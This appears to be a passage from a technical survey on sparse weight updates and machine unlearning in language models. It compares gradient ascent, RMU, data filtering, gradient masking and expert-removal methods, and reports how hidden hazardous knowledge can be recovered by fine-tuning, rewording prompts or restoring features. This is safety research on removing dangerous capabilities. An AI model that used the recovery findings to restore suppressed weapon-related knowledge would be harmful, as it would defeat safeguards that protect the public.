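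Later researchers questioned whether the other weights had really stayed the same. Many models store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a change must be at least about 1/256 of a weight's size to show up in this format. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical reinforcement learning step changes a weight by about 0.000003, so this weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed. A weight of 0.0005 could change after one step.

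One study found that about 99% of weights received a signal to change at each step, but about 99% had the same value afterwards in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small changes add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) likewise concludes that nearly all the weights can change in the precise copy while very few change in the 16-bit version.

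Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the most direct test in *RL's Razor*. They repeated the same training with 32-bit numbers and got identical performance without sparsity, so the sparsity wasn't necessary for the improvement.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Path Not Taken* that rounding exaggerates the sparsity, but argue that it can't fully explain it. Mukherjee and colleagues had ignored any change smaller than 0.00001, which is a large change for a very small weight. Using a test that accounts for each weight's size, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had changed between 8% and 64% of the weights.

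| | What they compared | Share of weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Before and after training, ignoring changes below 0.00001 | 68.5% to 96.0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Before and after training, allowing for each weight's size | 36% to 92% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | One training step and the next, in bfloat16 | about 99% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Before and after training with 32-bit numbers | none |

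Zhu and colleagues also compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained on different data, and found that training tended to change the same weights. In one layer, the overlap between two models' sets of changed weights (the number changed in both divided by the number changed in either) was about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.43 expected by chance. They attribute this to the structure of the original model, which steers changes towards certain regions.

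Rounding could produce part of this overlap too. All five models started with the same small weights, and small weights are the first to show a change. But the changed weights formed clear stripes across the matrices, which suggests that structure also contributes. Even where training changes the same weights in two models, it may change them differently. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the updates of two models trained by reinforcement learning are nearly orthogonal at each layer, meaning they point in almost unrelated directions.

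### Why a sparse change does not show a sparse home

Even if rounding played no part, the weights that change during training needn't be the ones that hold the ability. A few changes can redirect a calculation that depends on the whole network, as with the hundred random parameters, and the model might fail without the unchanged weights.

A sparse change to a model's weights does not prove that training only revealed an existing ability. In the largest Llama model that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, which has 70 billion weights, training changed 4.8% of the weights. That is about 3.4 billion weights, more than enough to hold a new skill.

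Sparsity may instead reflect how familiar the training data was. In one model, supervised training on correct answers the model had written itself changed only about 9% of the weights. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, changed more than 90% when the data was unlike the model's own writing. A model that already gives a good answer some of the time needs only a small change to give it more often. This fits elicitation, but locating the ability would need a different experiment.

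Restoring the changed weights to their old values would only bring back the earlier model, which might still solve the same problems with a better prompt or more attempts, so it wouldn't locate the ability. Setting them to zero would be as hard to interpret as any other pruning spread across the whole network.

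## What unlearning leaves in the weights

Developers sometimes want to remove an ability from a model permanently, for example because it could help someone build a weapon or because it came from private text. Retraining the model without the text that taught it the ability is usually too expensive, so they change the finished model instead. This is called unlearning. It uses a forget set, the data whose influence the procedure should remove, and a retain set, the data whose influence it should keep.

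Gradient ascent, a common method, reverses ordinary training to make the text in the forget set less likely. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on forget-set text towards a random direction while holding its activations on retain-set text in place. All three methods change how the model responds to certain text, but this can happen without the model losing any knowledge.

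### Three claims about a forgotten fact

Someone who says that a model has forgotten a fact could mean any of three things:

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The model no longer gives the answer | It fails questions about the fact |
| The model no longer represents the fact | Nothing in its activations or weights separates the right answer from a wrong one |
| The model is no closer to the fact than a model never trained on it | It needs as much new training as such a model to give the answer |

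When a model fails a question after unlearning, the failure shows only that it didn't give the answer when asked that way. The model may have lost the fact, or it may still retrieve the fact and then fail to write it down, because a change to any step in the long calculation behind an answer can spoil the result. Asking in another format has been enough to bring back supposedly forgotten answers.

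Testing the second claim requires looking inside the model. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) try to do this without retraining. They take the model's activations on a question about a subject, such as Harry Potter, and subtract its activations on the same question with the identifying names removed. Across many such questions, the differences should point in similar directions if the model contains knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't.

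In all ten models tested, the differences were more scattered for invented authors, whom no model could have read about, than for Harry Potter. The choice of subjects may explain part of that gap. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the 100 questions about invented authors must cover at least five people, since the benchmark has only 20 questions on each.

After unlearning, putting examples in the prompt generally recovered less knowledge from models with more scattered differences. The correlation was moderate, at about −0.5, and its direction could change with other recovery methods.

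Tests of activations can also miss knowledge that is still in the weights. Simple classifiers that read the activations of RMU models perform poorly, but other researchers have extracted the supposedly forgotten answers from such models with specially written prompts.

Testing the third claim requires a comparison with a model that was never trained on the forget set. As Peleg and colleagues point out, hardly anyone can afford to train one. The most useful tests of unlearning therefore work without such a model.

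### Training on some forgotten facts and asking about others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts with a strict definition of removal. The mutual information between the answer to a question and the unlearned weights should be zero, meaning that the weights don't help in guessing the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning removes this fact from a model, the final weights should not differ in any predictable way from what they would have been if the year had been 1949 and the model had learned and then unlearned that instead.

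The definition applies only to facts that can't be inferred from general knowledge. For example, a model that was never trained on text about the organisation could still rule out a founding date of a million years ago.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with a procedure that they call retraining on T:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some doesn't help with guessing the rest.
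2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into two groups, T and V.
4. Fine-tune the unlearned model on the facts in T.
5. Ask it about the facts in V.

Fine-tuning on T can't teach the model the facts in V, because T contains no information about them. If the model can now answer questions about V, the answers must already have been in its weights. This avoids a problem with older tests, which measured how quickly a model relearned the forgotten material itself. To judge whether that relearning is suspiciously quick, a tester needs to compare it with that of a model that never learned the material.

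The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its original training: the years of major events in the 20th century, questions from MMLU, and questions from WMDP, a benchmark of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The WMDP set left out questions that overlapped or tested skills. Each test used 628 facts to retrain the model and 157 to question it afterward. The unlearning used plain sentences and the test used multiple-choice questions, so a method couldn't succeed by suppressing one format.

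They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each adjusted so that performance on material the model should keep fell by no more than 5%. They then compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining) ÷ (original model's accuracy on V after retraining)

The rate was at least 88% for every method on all three sets of facts, so most of the knowledge had been hidden rather than removed. In one series of tests with RMU, stronger unlearning reduced accuracy on material the model should have kept to as low as 25%, but retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material.

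The ratio somewhat overstates recovery because it doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% on four-option questions and the unlearned one scores 62% after retraining. The recovery rate is 89%, but a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing and have a recovery rate of 36%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores gives a recovery rate of 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

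### What the retraining test can miss

The results were different for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented people's birth years and then tried to make it unlearn them. RMU again left most of the facts recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%, about what guessing would produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially, which makes them easier to remove. Researchers who test unlearning on made-up facts may therefore overestimate how well a method would work on knowledge from the original training.

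They also checked that the test can detect knowledge that is definitely there. They taught a model invented birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so the layers that had learned the facts stayed the same. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell from 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

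A low recovery rate would be weaker evidence than a high one, because if unlearning hid each fact in a different place, retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test is also hard to extend to skills. A tester can find hundreds of independent dates, but can't split the ability to program into hundreds of independent pieces, because practice on one programming problem helps with the next.

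### When unrelated text brings answers back

Fine-tuning on unrelated text can also restore forgotten answers. Some researchers had concluded that recovery depends mostly on how close the new text is to the forgotten subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) noticed that the comparison behind this conclusion gave the closer texts more training steps. When they repeated it with equal numbers of steps and used the best score reached during training, most of the difference disappeared. In a model that had unlearned Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

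The score measured how closely the model's wording matched the original model's answers, so that result doesn't necessarily mean that the model recalled any facts. Unlearning can leave a model writing mostly nonsense, and any training that gets it writing ordinary sentences again would raise the score.

A second experiment avoids this problem by counting only exact names. Yoon and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors, and a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned all of them. They made the model unlearn ten authors, then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. One set asked about the same authors but not their names, such as where they were born. The other asked for the names of different authors, in the same words as the forgotten questions.

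Training on similarly worded questions restored far more of the forgotten names than training on questions about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, a few updates on the similarly worded questions brought names back, while the questions about the same authors restored none. The similarly worded questions didn't contain the names, so the model must have kept them.

To explain this, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and keywords, such as the name that follows. They measured how improbable unlearning had made each part, given the words before it. Unlearning suppressed the template more than the keywords, and the gap grew with further unlearning.

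Suppose an unlearned model gives the first word of the usual answer a probability of one in a million, but would still give the right name a probability of 30% once it had produced the words before it. The model would fail almost every time someone asked. Training it on similar questions about other people would restore the opening words, which lets the model reach the name. Like the wrapper that Jain and colleagues found in their counting networks, unlearning here affects how the model uses the information more than whether it has it.

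The remedy is to paraphrase the forget set before unlearning, so that no single template stands out. With paraphrased questions, unlearning suppressed templates and names about equally, and after 50 steps the names no longer returned in the same retraining test. Paraphrasing also preserved more of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, raising its average score on the retained authors from 0.16 to 0.31.

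This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the names are gone. The researchers retrained on authors the model was supposed to remember, whereas Deeb and Roger's test would retrain on some of the forgotten ones. The model had also learned about these authors through fine-tuning, and facts learned that way may be easier to remove.

### Putting old features back into image models

In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for forgotten categories inside image classifiers. They used a network pretrained on a very large image collection and fine-tuned on two smaller sets of ten categories each. Most of the 12 unlearning methods they applied reduced accuracy on the category chosen for removal, such as birds, to zero or nearly zero.

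The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features specific to the forgotten category. They then showed a picture to both the original and the unlearned network, and moved the unlearned network's values for these features towards the original's. If the unlearned network then recognised the bird, they concluded that the unlearning method had only suppressed the category. For eight of the 12 methods, accuracy rose above 80% on both sets of pictures at one or more of the three layers they tested.

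However, one of those eight was supposed to be the standard for true forgetting. This network was reset to its state before fine-tuning, then trained on only the other nine categories. Restoring the features raised its accuracy on birds from zero to between 96% and 99.6%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the first stage of training, which had already taught the network general features that distinguish birds.

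The network may still be able to detect birds after unlearning, but the researchers gave it much of the answer in this test. They took the restored values from a network that recognises birds, given the same picture, and multiplied the difference between the two networks by ten. A network that had completely lost its ability to detect birds might pass if its later layers still responded to the signal. The result shows that those layers can use the old features, but not that the earlier layers still produce them.

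A failure to restore accuracy is also ambiguous. Restored accuracy was 0% throughout for EU-K, a method that resets some layers. The category may be gone, or the reset layers may no longer respond to features in the original network's form. Le and colleagues' grafting experiments avoided the first problem by adding the same value for every question.

### A signal below the threshold

Unlearning can turn an active part of a network into one that looks dead. Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to the sum of a ReLU neuron whose bias is zero, so the neuron outputs 0.5 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. If unlearning lowers the bias to −0.6, the sums become −0.1 and −0.6, and ReLU turns both into zero. The neuron never fires, but its sums before ReLU still differ by 0.5 depending on whether the feature is present.

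*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, September 2026) showed that training can produce this situation in a toy network. The network compresses 16 features into four dimensions and then reconstructs them, so the features have to share space. In the main experiment, two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions. Removing B's direction would therefore remove A as well, but training can suppress B's output without changing A's.

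To measure what was left, they used the probability that an input containing B produces a higher output than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then restored a single number, B's bias, to its earlier value:

| Type of network | Before suppression | After suppression | Bias restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer after compression, ReLU | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Two layers after compression, ReLU | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
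| One layer after compression, GELU | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In the simplest network, a single number was enough to restore most of the ability to detect B, but the recovery was partial. In a larger group of 100 such networks, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs that contained B, with a cutoff chosen to give about 1% false alarms. The researchers had frozen the compression step during suppression, so the information about B was bound to survive up to that point. They tested only whether the output could use it again.

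A larger output is not enough to show recovery. When Samanta and colleagues removed the minus sign from the suppressed sums instead of restoring the bias, the output grew, but it was largest when B was absent. Anyone who tested only inputs containing B would have mistaken this for recovery, but the score fell to 0.16, much worse than guessing.

The fix worked poorly in the network with an extra layer, because training had changed that layer too. With GELU, suppression made the output tiny but left the ranking intact, so there was nothing to restore. Most current language models use smooth functions such as GELU, which may shrink a suppressed signal without cutting it off completely.

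When training could also change the compression step, B's contribution shrank from 0.2 to about 0.002, and restoring the bias no longer helped. Training on the other 15 outputs alone had almost the same effect. B shares space with the other features and disturbs their reconstruction, so shrinking B lets the network reconstruct them more accurately. After B shrank, a flexible classifier could still detect it in the compressed values with a score of 0.72, although a simple one did little better than guessing. Adding a little noise reduced the flexible classifier's score to about 0.5, which is also close to guessing.

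Samanta and colleagues say their study doesn't establish that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics. Their network is very small, the hidden feature is a known part of the input, and their fix requires a saved copy of the old bias.

It does show that the same inactivity can have different causes. A count of dead neurons would include B's output alongside neurons that never learned anything. More test questions wouldn't tell them apart, because even an input containing B no longer activates the output. This is still suppression, since the information reaches the output and is blocked there, but the output's firing rate looks like that of an unused part.

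### Routing around the experts that know

Unlearning can make a mixture-of-experts model stop routing relevant questions to an expert while leaving that expert's knowledge intact. *SEUF* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to report this. In its tests on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, text from the WMDP forget set went mostly to about six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer. As gradient ascent progressed, the router selected fewer and fewer of the experts it had originally chosen for that text.

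The shift in routing makes unlearning look more successful than it is. The model does badly on the forget set because the router now sends the questions to experts that store little information about the subject. Further unlearning then damages these experts, which the model needs for other tasks. In Qwen1.5-MoE, RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP from 42% to 26%, close to guessing, but also reduced it on MMLU from 60% to 36%.

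Even if the router is frozen, the experts it selects can still change, because its selection depends on its input as well as its weights. If unlearning changes an expert in one layer, the next layer's router receives different input and may select different experts.

Zhuang and colleagues' method, SEUF, finds the expert most involved with the forget set and changes only that expert and its router. It also adds a penalty that keeps the router selecting that expert. Used with RMU on Qwen1.5-MoE, SEUF changed 0.06% of the weights and raised MMLU accuracy to 54%, while WMDP accuracy stayed at 25%. In a test on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an automated search found no prompts that brought back forgotten answers.

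Such a small change is an advantage, but it is also a reason for caution, because several experts in each layer handle the subject the model is meant to forget. Changing only one of them leaves the knowledge in the others intact.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GRIP*, make this objection and take another approach. They argue that it is easier for unlearning to change the router than to remove knowledge from the experts, since the router's small set of weights controls access to every expert in the layer. GRIP restricts changes to the router so that text from the retain set keeps going to the same experts, but lets unlearning change any expert.

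Routing stability is the number of experts selected both before and after unlearning, divided by the number selected at either time. Across several unlearning methods applied to Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects eight experts per token, GRIP raised stability from as low as 0.21 to at least 0.94. A stability of 0.21 means about three of the eight experts stayed the same, while 0.94 means nearly all of them did. With RMU, one of these unlearning methods, GRIP raised accuracy on retained knowledge from 35% to 65%, while accuracy on the forgotten material stayed near 25%.

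These stability figures were measured on the retain set, so they explain why the model keeps its other abilities but don't show which experts receive questions about the forgotten subject. The router uses the same weights for both kinds of text, which limits how differently it can route them, but it could still send questions about the forgotten subject to different experts.

A test of whether the bypassed experts still hold the knowledge provides more direct evidence. Recovery was 11% after ordinary unlearning, 8% with SEUF and 3% with GRIP. Zhu and colleagues describe these figures as the share of forgotten questions recovered, but the figures equal the rise in accuracy in percentage points. After ordinary unlearning, for example, accuracy rose from 26% to 37% on questions where guessing scores 25%.

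The 11% is therefore a rise in percentage points, not a share of what the model knew before unlearning. If the original model had scored 60%, for example, a rise of 11 points would be about a third of the 34 points lost. A different test might recover more, so the figure also doesn't mean that ordinary unlearning erased the other 89%. GRIP's 3% is small enough to be noise, which is a good sign, but retraining on some of the forgotten facts would be a stricter test.

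Simple changes to the prompt recovered about as much: 11.5% after ordinary unlearning, 8.5% with SEUF and 4.5% with GRIP. The knowledge was therefore not completely inaccessible after ordinary unlearning or SEUF. Perhaps the new wording made the router select the original experts again, or other experts also stored some of the answers.

GRIP also leaves the third claim open. It keeps the router close to the original model's, but a model that had never seen the forget set would probably have developed a different router. On a separate benchmark of news articles, Zhu and colleagues used a more suitable reference, a copy of the model fine-tuned without the forgotten articles. They could distinguish every unlearned model they tested from this copy, and every one treated the forgotten articles as less familiar than the copy did. A model can therefore stop reproducing a text and still show signs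 of having been trained to avoid it.

Router shifts are the closest thing in language models to the hidden ability this reference is about. Before unlearning, a question about the subject would activate the experts that could answer it. Afterwards, it no longer does, so a benchmark on that subject can miss the ability. A survey of how often each expert is active could also easily overlook it, because an expert that no longer receives questions about computer security may still activate often for questions about cooking.

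### Leaving the material out

A model that never reads about a subject has no hidden knowledge of it. Developers can filter the training data, using a classifier to find and remove documents on the subject before training begins. This comes closest to satisfying the third claim, because the resulting model was never trained on the material, apart from whatever the classifier missed.

Filtered models appear to be much harder to restore than unlearned ones. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about biological threats. Deeb and Roger needed only 628 facts to recover most of what unlearning had hidden.

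Filtering also has drawbacks. Developers have to decide what to remove before training, so they can't use it on an existing model. A strict filter removes useful text on neighbouring subjects, while a lenient one misses some of the dangerous material. A model may also learn part of the subject indirectly from the remaining text, as it could learn some medicine from biology textbooks.

### Suppressing a subject during training

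In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi asked whether developers could go further than filtering. They trained language models with 113 million to about one billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training text. They then used the most medical quarter of the removed text for suppression, taking one step of gradient ascent on it after every 50 steps of ordinary training.

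To test how well the ignorance lasted, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a large collection of medical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text. The table gives the number of tokens this took, in millions:

| Model size (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering out single tokens | Filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
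| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during training multiplied the fine-tuning needed to restore the capability by about 20, while RMU after training multiplied it by only 1.5. The advantage of suppression during training grew with model size, though the researchers used somewhat weaker suppression in the largest model, so the comparison across sizes isn't exact. General language ability barely declined, but the largest model did slightly worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

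These amounts are small in absolute terms. Two million tokens is about as much text as 15 to 20 books, and roughly 0.01% of the largest model's training data. Every model eventually reached the target. Glarou and Jaggi claim only that suppression makes the knowledge harder to acquire, for the attacks and model sizes they tested.

Filtering alone resisted only 100,000 tokens here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report resistance to 300 million. The two studies used different models and subjects, and probably also measured different things. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and common vocabulary, which takes far less text than learning specific facts about biological threats.

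DETER's results also complicate the third claim. The unlearned model needs 20 times as much training to learn the subject as a model that was merely kept away from it. Something in its weights must be interfering with learning, which raises the question of whether it also has medical knowledge that it doesn't show.

A model's error on a subject after unlearning is a poor guide to how much knowledge of it remains in the weights. Glarou and Jaggi compared two versions of a model with 224 million weights. In one, suppression and ordinary training shared their optimiser state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size and direction of each update. In the other, the averages were separate. By the end of training, prediction error on medical text had risen about three times as much in the version with shared averages. Yet that version needed less fine-tuning to recover, 2.5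 times as much as with filtering alone, compared with 3.4 times for the version with separate averages. Nearly all the extra error from sharing disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning, much as it would if fine-tuning had removed a thin layer of suppression.

Filtering should reduce the amount of knowledge there is to hide. Without it, ordinary training keeps teaching the model medicine while suppression works against it, and Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a large model might have enough capacity to keep the knowledge and also learn not to show it. In their smallest model, suppression alone did make recovery harder, but combining it with filtering achieved more for the same loss of general ability. They leave open whether suppressed models contain less medical knowledge than filtered ones or only organise it differently. Deeb and Roger's test could help answer this. It would fine-tune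 the suppressed model on some of the medical facts in the suppressed documents, then ask about others that can't be inferred from them, and check whether it does better than a model trained with filtering alone.

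## Training a model so that a capability sits in a removable part

Filtering is meant to keep a subject out of a model's weights. Another approach is to let the model learn the subject but control which weights store it, so that developers can delete those weights later. The capability should then sit in a known part of the model by design. Comparing such a model with an ordinary one gives some idea of how far ordinary training separates capabilities, and of what developers give up by separating them deliberately.

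### Gradient routing

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to limit which weights chosen text can change. The model still uses its whole network to predict the next token, but the gradients from that text reach only a designated region, which the researchers delete after training.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to handle stories about trees and forests. When every such story was labeled, filtering them out of the training data produced the removal that was hardest to undo. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did, though the model also got worse at other stories.

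Cloud and colleagues attribute the advantage to an effect they call absorption. Once the region contains features useful for a subject, those features also help predict unlabelled text on it, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from. In another model, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the list of numbers that passes between layers. That position also became associated with "Oregon" and "Texas".

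Neurons set aside for one capability can also support others. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology terms to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss (the average prediction error) by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The loss showed the expected larger increase on biology text only after some further training on web text and then on two of the biology documents. The increases were then 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on web text.

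### Selective gradient masking, step by step

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It divides the training text into forget text, retain text and unlabelled text, and works as follows:

1. **Mark the parameters.** In each layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 neurons become forget parameters. The rest are retain parameters.
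2. **Train on forget text.** The whole network makes the prediction, and the program calculates all the gradients as usual. It then sets the gradients of the retain parameters to zero, so only the forget parameters change.
3. **Train on retain text.** The program sets the forget parameters to zero while the model makes its prediction. The model therefore learns to manage without them, and this text doesn't change them.
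4. **Train on unlabelled text.** Nothing is masked, and every parameter can change.
5. **Delete.** After training, the program sets the forget parameters to zero for good.

Step 3 should prevent the problem in the virology experiment, where ordinary text had come to depend on the designated neurons.

Selective gradient masking masks the gradients of parameters, whereas Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of activations. Training calculates gradients backwards, from the output towards the input. If the program blocks the gradient at a neuron's activation, the weights that carry the neuron's output onwards have already received their gradients, so forget text still changes them. The block also distorts the gradients in earlier layers. Suppose that increasing an early forget weight would raise the error by 0.2 through later forget neurons, but lower it by 0.9 through later retain neurons.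 The weight should increase, but if the path through the retain neurons is blocked, only the 0.2 is counted and training decreases the weight. Selective gradient masking avoids both problems because it calculates every gradient correctly before discarding the unwanted ones.

The difference was large in practice. When Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology with the older method, the model finished at about the level a model trained on filtered text had reached 20% of the way through training.

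### Results against filtering and unlearning

In a controlled test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled. After they deleted the removable part, the model's loss on Spanish was almost as high as that of a model trained on perfectly filtered text. Its loss on English was about the same as that of a model 80% of the way through training on text from a filter that caught 99% of the Spanish.

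They then trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and removed biology. They compared it with a weak filter, which left out biology articles, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, they calculated how much less computing an unfiltered model would have needed to do equally well:

| Subject | Selective gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
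|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% less | 95% less | 96% less |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% less | 7% less | 67% less |
| General knowledge | 5% less | 10% more | 15% more |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they spent the saved computing on more general text.

Deleting the forget parameters was also hard to reverse. When fine-tuned on an equal mixture of biology and other text, the model needed 350 steps to match an unfiltered model on biology, as did the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 325 steps, and a model unlearned with RMU needed only 50. However, some of the removal may be superficial. Shilov and colleagues also compared the masked model with a weakly filtered one whose training they had stopped early, so that both started with the same general ability. The masked model's loss on biology fell faster at first, before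 the two models' losses converged.

The model was poor at biology even before its forget parameters were deleted. It performed only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 85% less computing, so much of the apparent removal was a failure to learn. A looser version, with 256 forget neurons per layer and some weights that all text could change, performed like an unfiltered model trained with 30% less computing before deletion and 88% less after it. This version removed slightly less, but it is better evidence that a capability can sit in a removable part, because the model had most of the capability before deletion.

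### How much leaks out

Mislabelled text is the main way for a subject to reach the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues measured this in the Spanish experiment:

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss on Spanish) ÷ (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

With 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the removable part was deleted, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because an ordinary model learns from whatever the filter misses.

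Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these models are tiny. The leakage figures may be too low, because deleting parameters can make a model treat Spanish words as almost impossible, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not in their leakage measurements.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used larger models, with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They measured performance by the compute ratio, the share of its training an ordinary model would need to do equally well, which should be low for a removed subject. With complete labels, the method's results were close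 to those of filtering at every model size. With half the labels missing, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering.

They also varied how often text on a special subject could change the shared weights as well as its own module. This experiment used children's stories, with four topics as the special subjects:

| | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
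|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes shared weights | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Always changes shared weights | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Models trained on filtered data score 0.78 on topics they have never seen because all the stories use similar language, so a score of about 0.78 indicates that nothing has leaked. When the text always updated the shared weights, the model scored well above this on the removed topics, even though each topic had its own module. A dedicated module was therefore not enough to keep a topic out of the shared weights. But always updating the shared weights also improved performance on the topics the model kept, and its score on other stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97.

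### Moving knowledge in a finished model

These methods require training from the beginning. In October 2026, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to do something similar with mixture-of-experts models that had already learned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Their method, REX, works as follows:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router favours most on hazardous text compared with general text. Copy them to create new "target experts", and weaken the originals by multiplying their weights by a number between 0.3 and 0.7.
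2. Freeze the parts that all tokens share, such as the attention heads and shared experts.
3. Train on both kinds of text. Hazardous text can change only the target experts and the routers. General text can change only the original experts and the routers, and the program blocks the router from selecting target experts for it. Extra penalties push the router to send hazardous text to the target experts and keep general text away.
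4. Remove the target experts.
5. Apply RMU to what remains.

The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, excluding the life-science portions.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Target experts removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
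| Target experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| RMU alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Removing the target experts left between 65% and 84% of the original score above guessing, so most of the knowledge was outside the designated part. RMU then hid most of the remaining knowledge. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning without the life-science data brought the score back almost exactly to its level before RMU, but did not reverse the loss from removing the experts.

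Jin and colleagues got better results by putting the target experts back before fine-tuning and removing them again afterwards. The final scores were 42.8%, 55.0% and 41.3%. They suggest that the router keeps sending hazardous text to the target experts, so any new learning about it goes there too. A developer can put the experts back for fine-tuning before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version can only fine-tune the model without them, so their results may be closer to the higher scores in the table.

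The target experts may also store less of the knowledge than they appear to. Jin and colleagues conclude that the experts store it because returning them to the Qwen3.5 model after RMU raised its score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But RMU had changed only three early layers, and the returned experts let hazardous text bypass many of the altered weights. Before RMU, the same experts made a difference of only 19 points, which is a better estimate of their contribution.

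Intern-S2 scored 78.9% with eight random original experts removed from each layer and 64.3% with the target experts removed, so simply having fewer experts doesn't explain the lower score. But the target experts in the biology models received 65% to 76% of the routing weight on hazardous text, far more than random experts would, so part of the drop could come from disrupted routing. Removing experts with similar routing weight would be a fairer comparison.

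A part can be removable even if the model uses it heavily. In Intern-S2, the biology experts still received 20% of the routing weight on general text, compared with an even share of about 3%, yet removing them lowered the MMLU score by only one point.

### Harmless knowledge that goes too

Removing a model's knowledge of one subject also lowers its accuracy on related subjects. Deleting the target experts and applying RMU cut Intern-S2's accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU from 88.7% to 68.2%, while its accuracy on all other subjects fell only from 84.4% to 83.2%. The version with cybersecurity knowledge removed lost 15 points on computer science. With RMU alone, Intern-S2 kept 85.8% accuracy on biology and health, but fine-tuning then restored much more of its hazardous knowledge.

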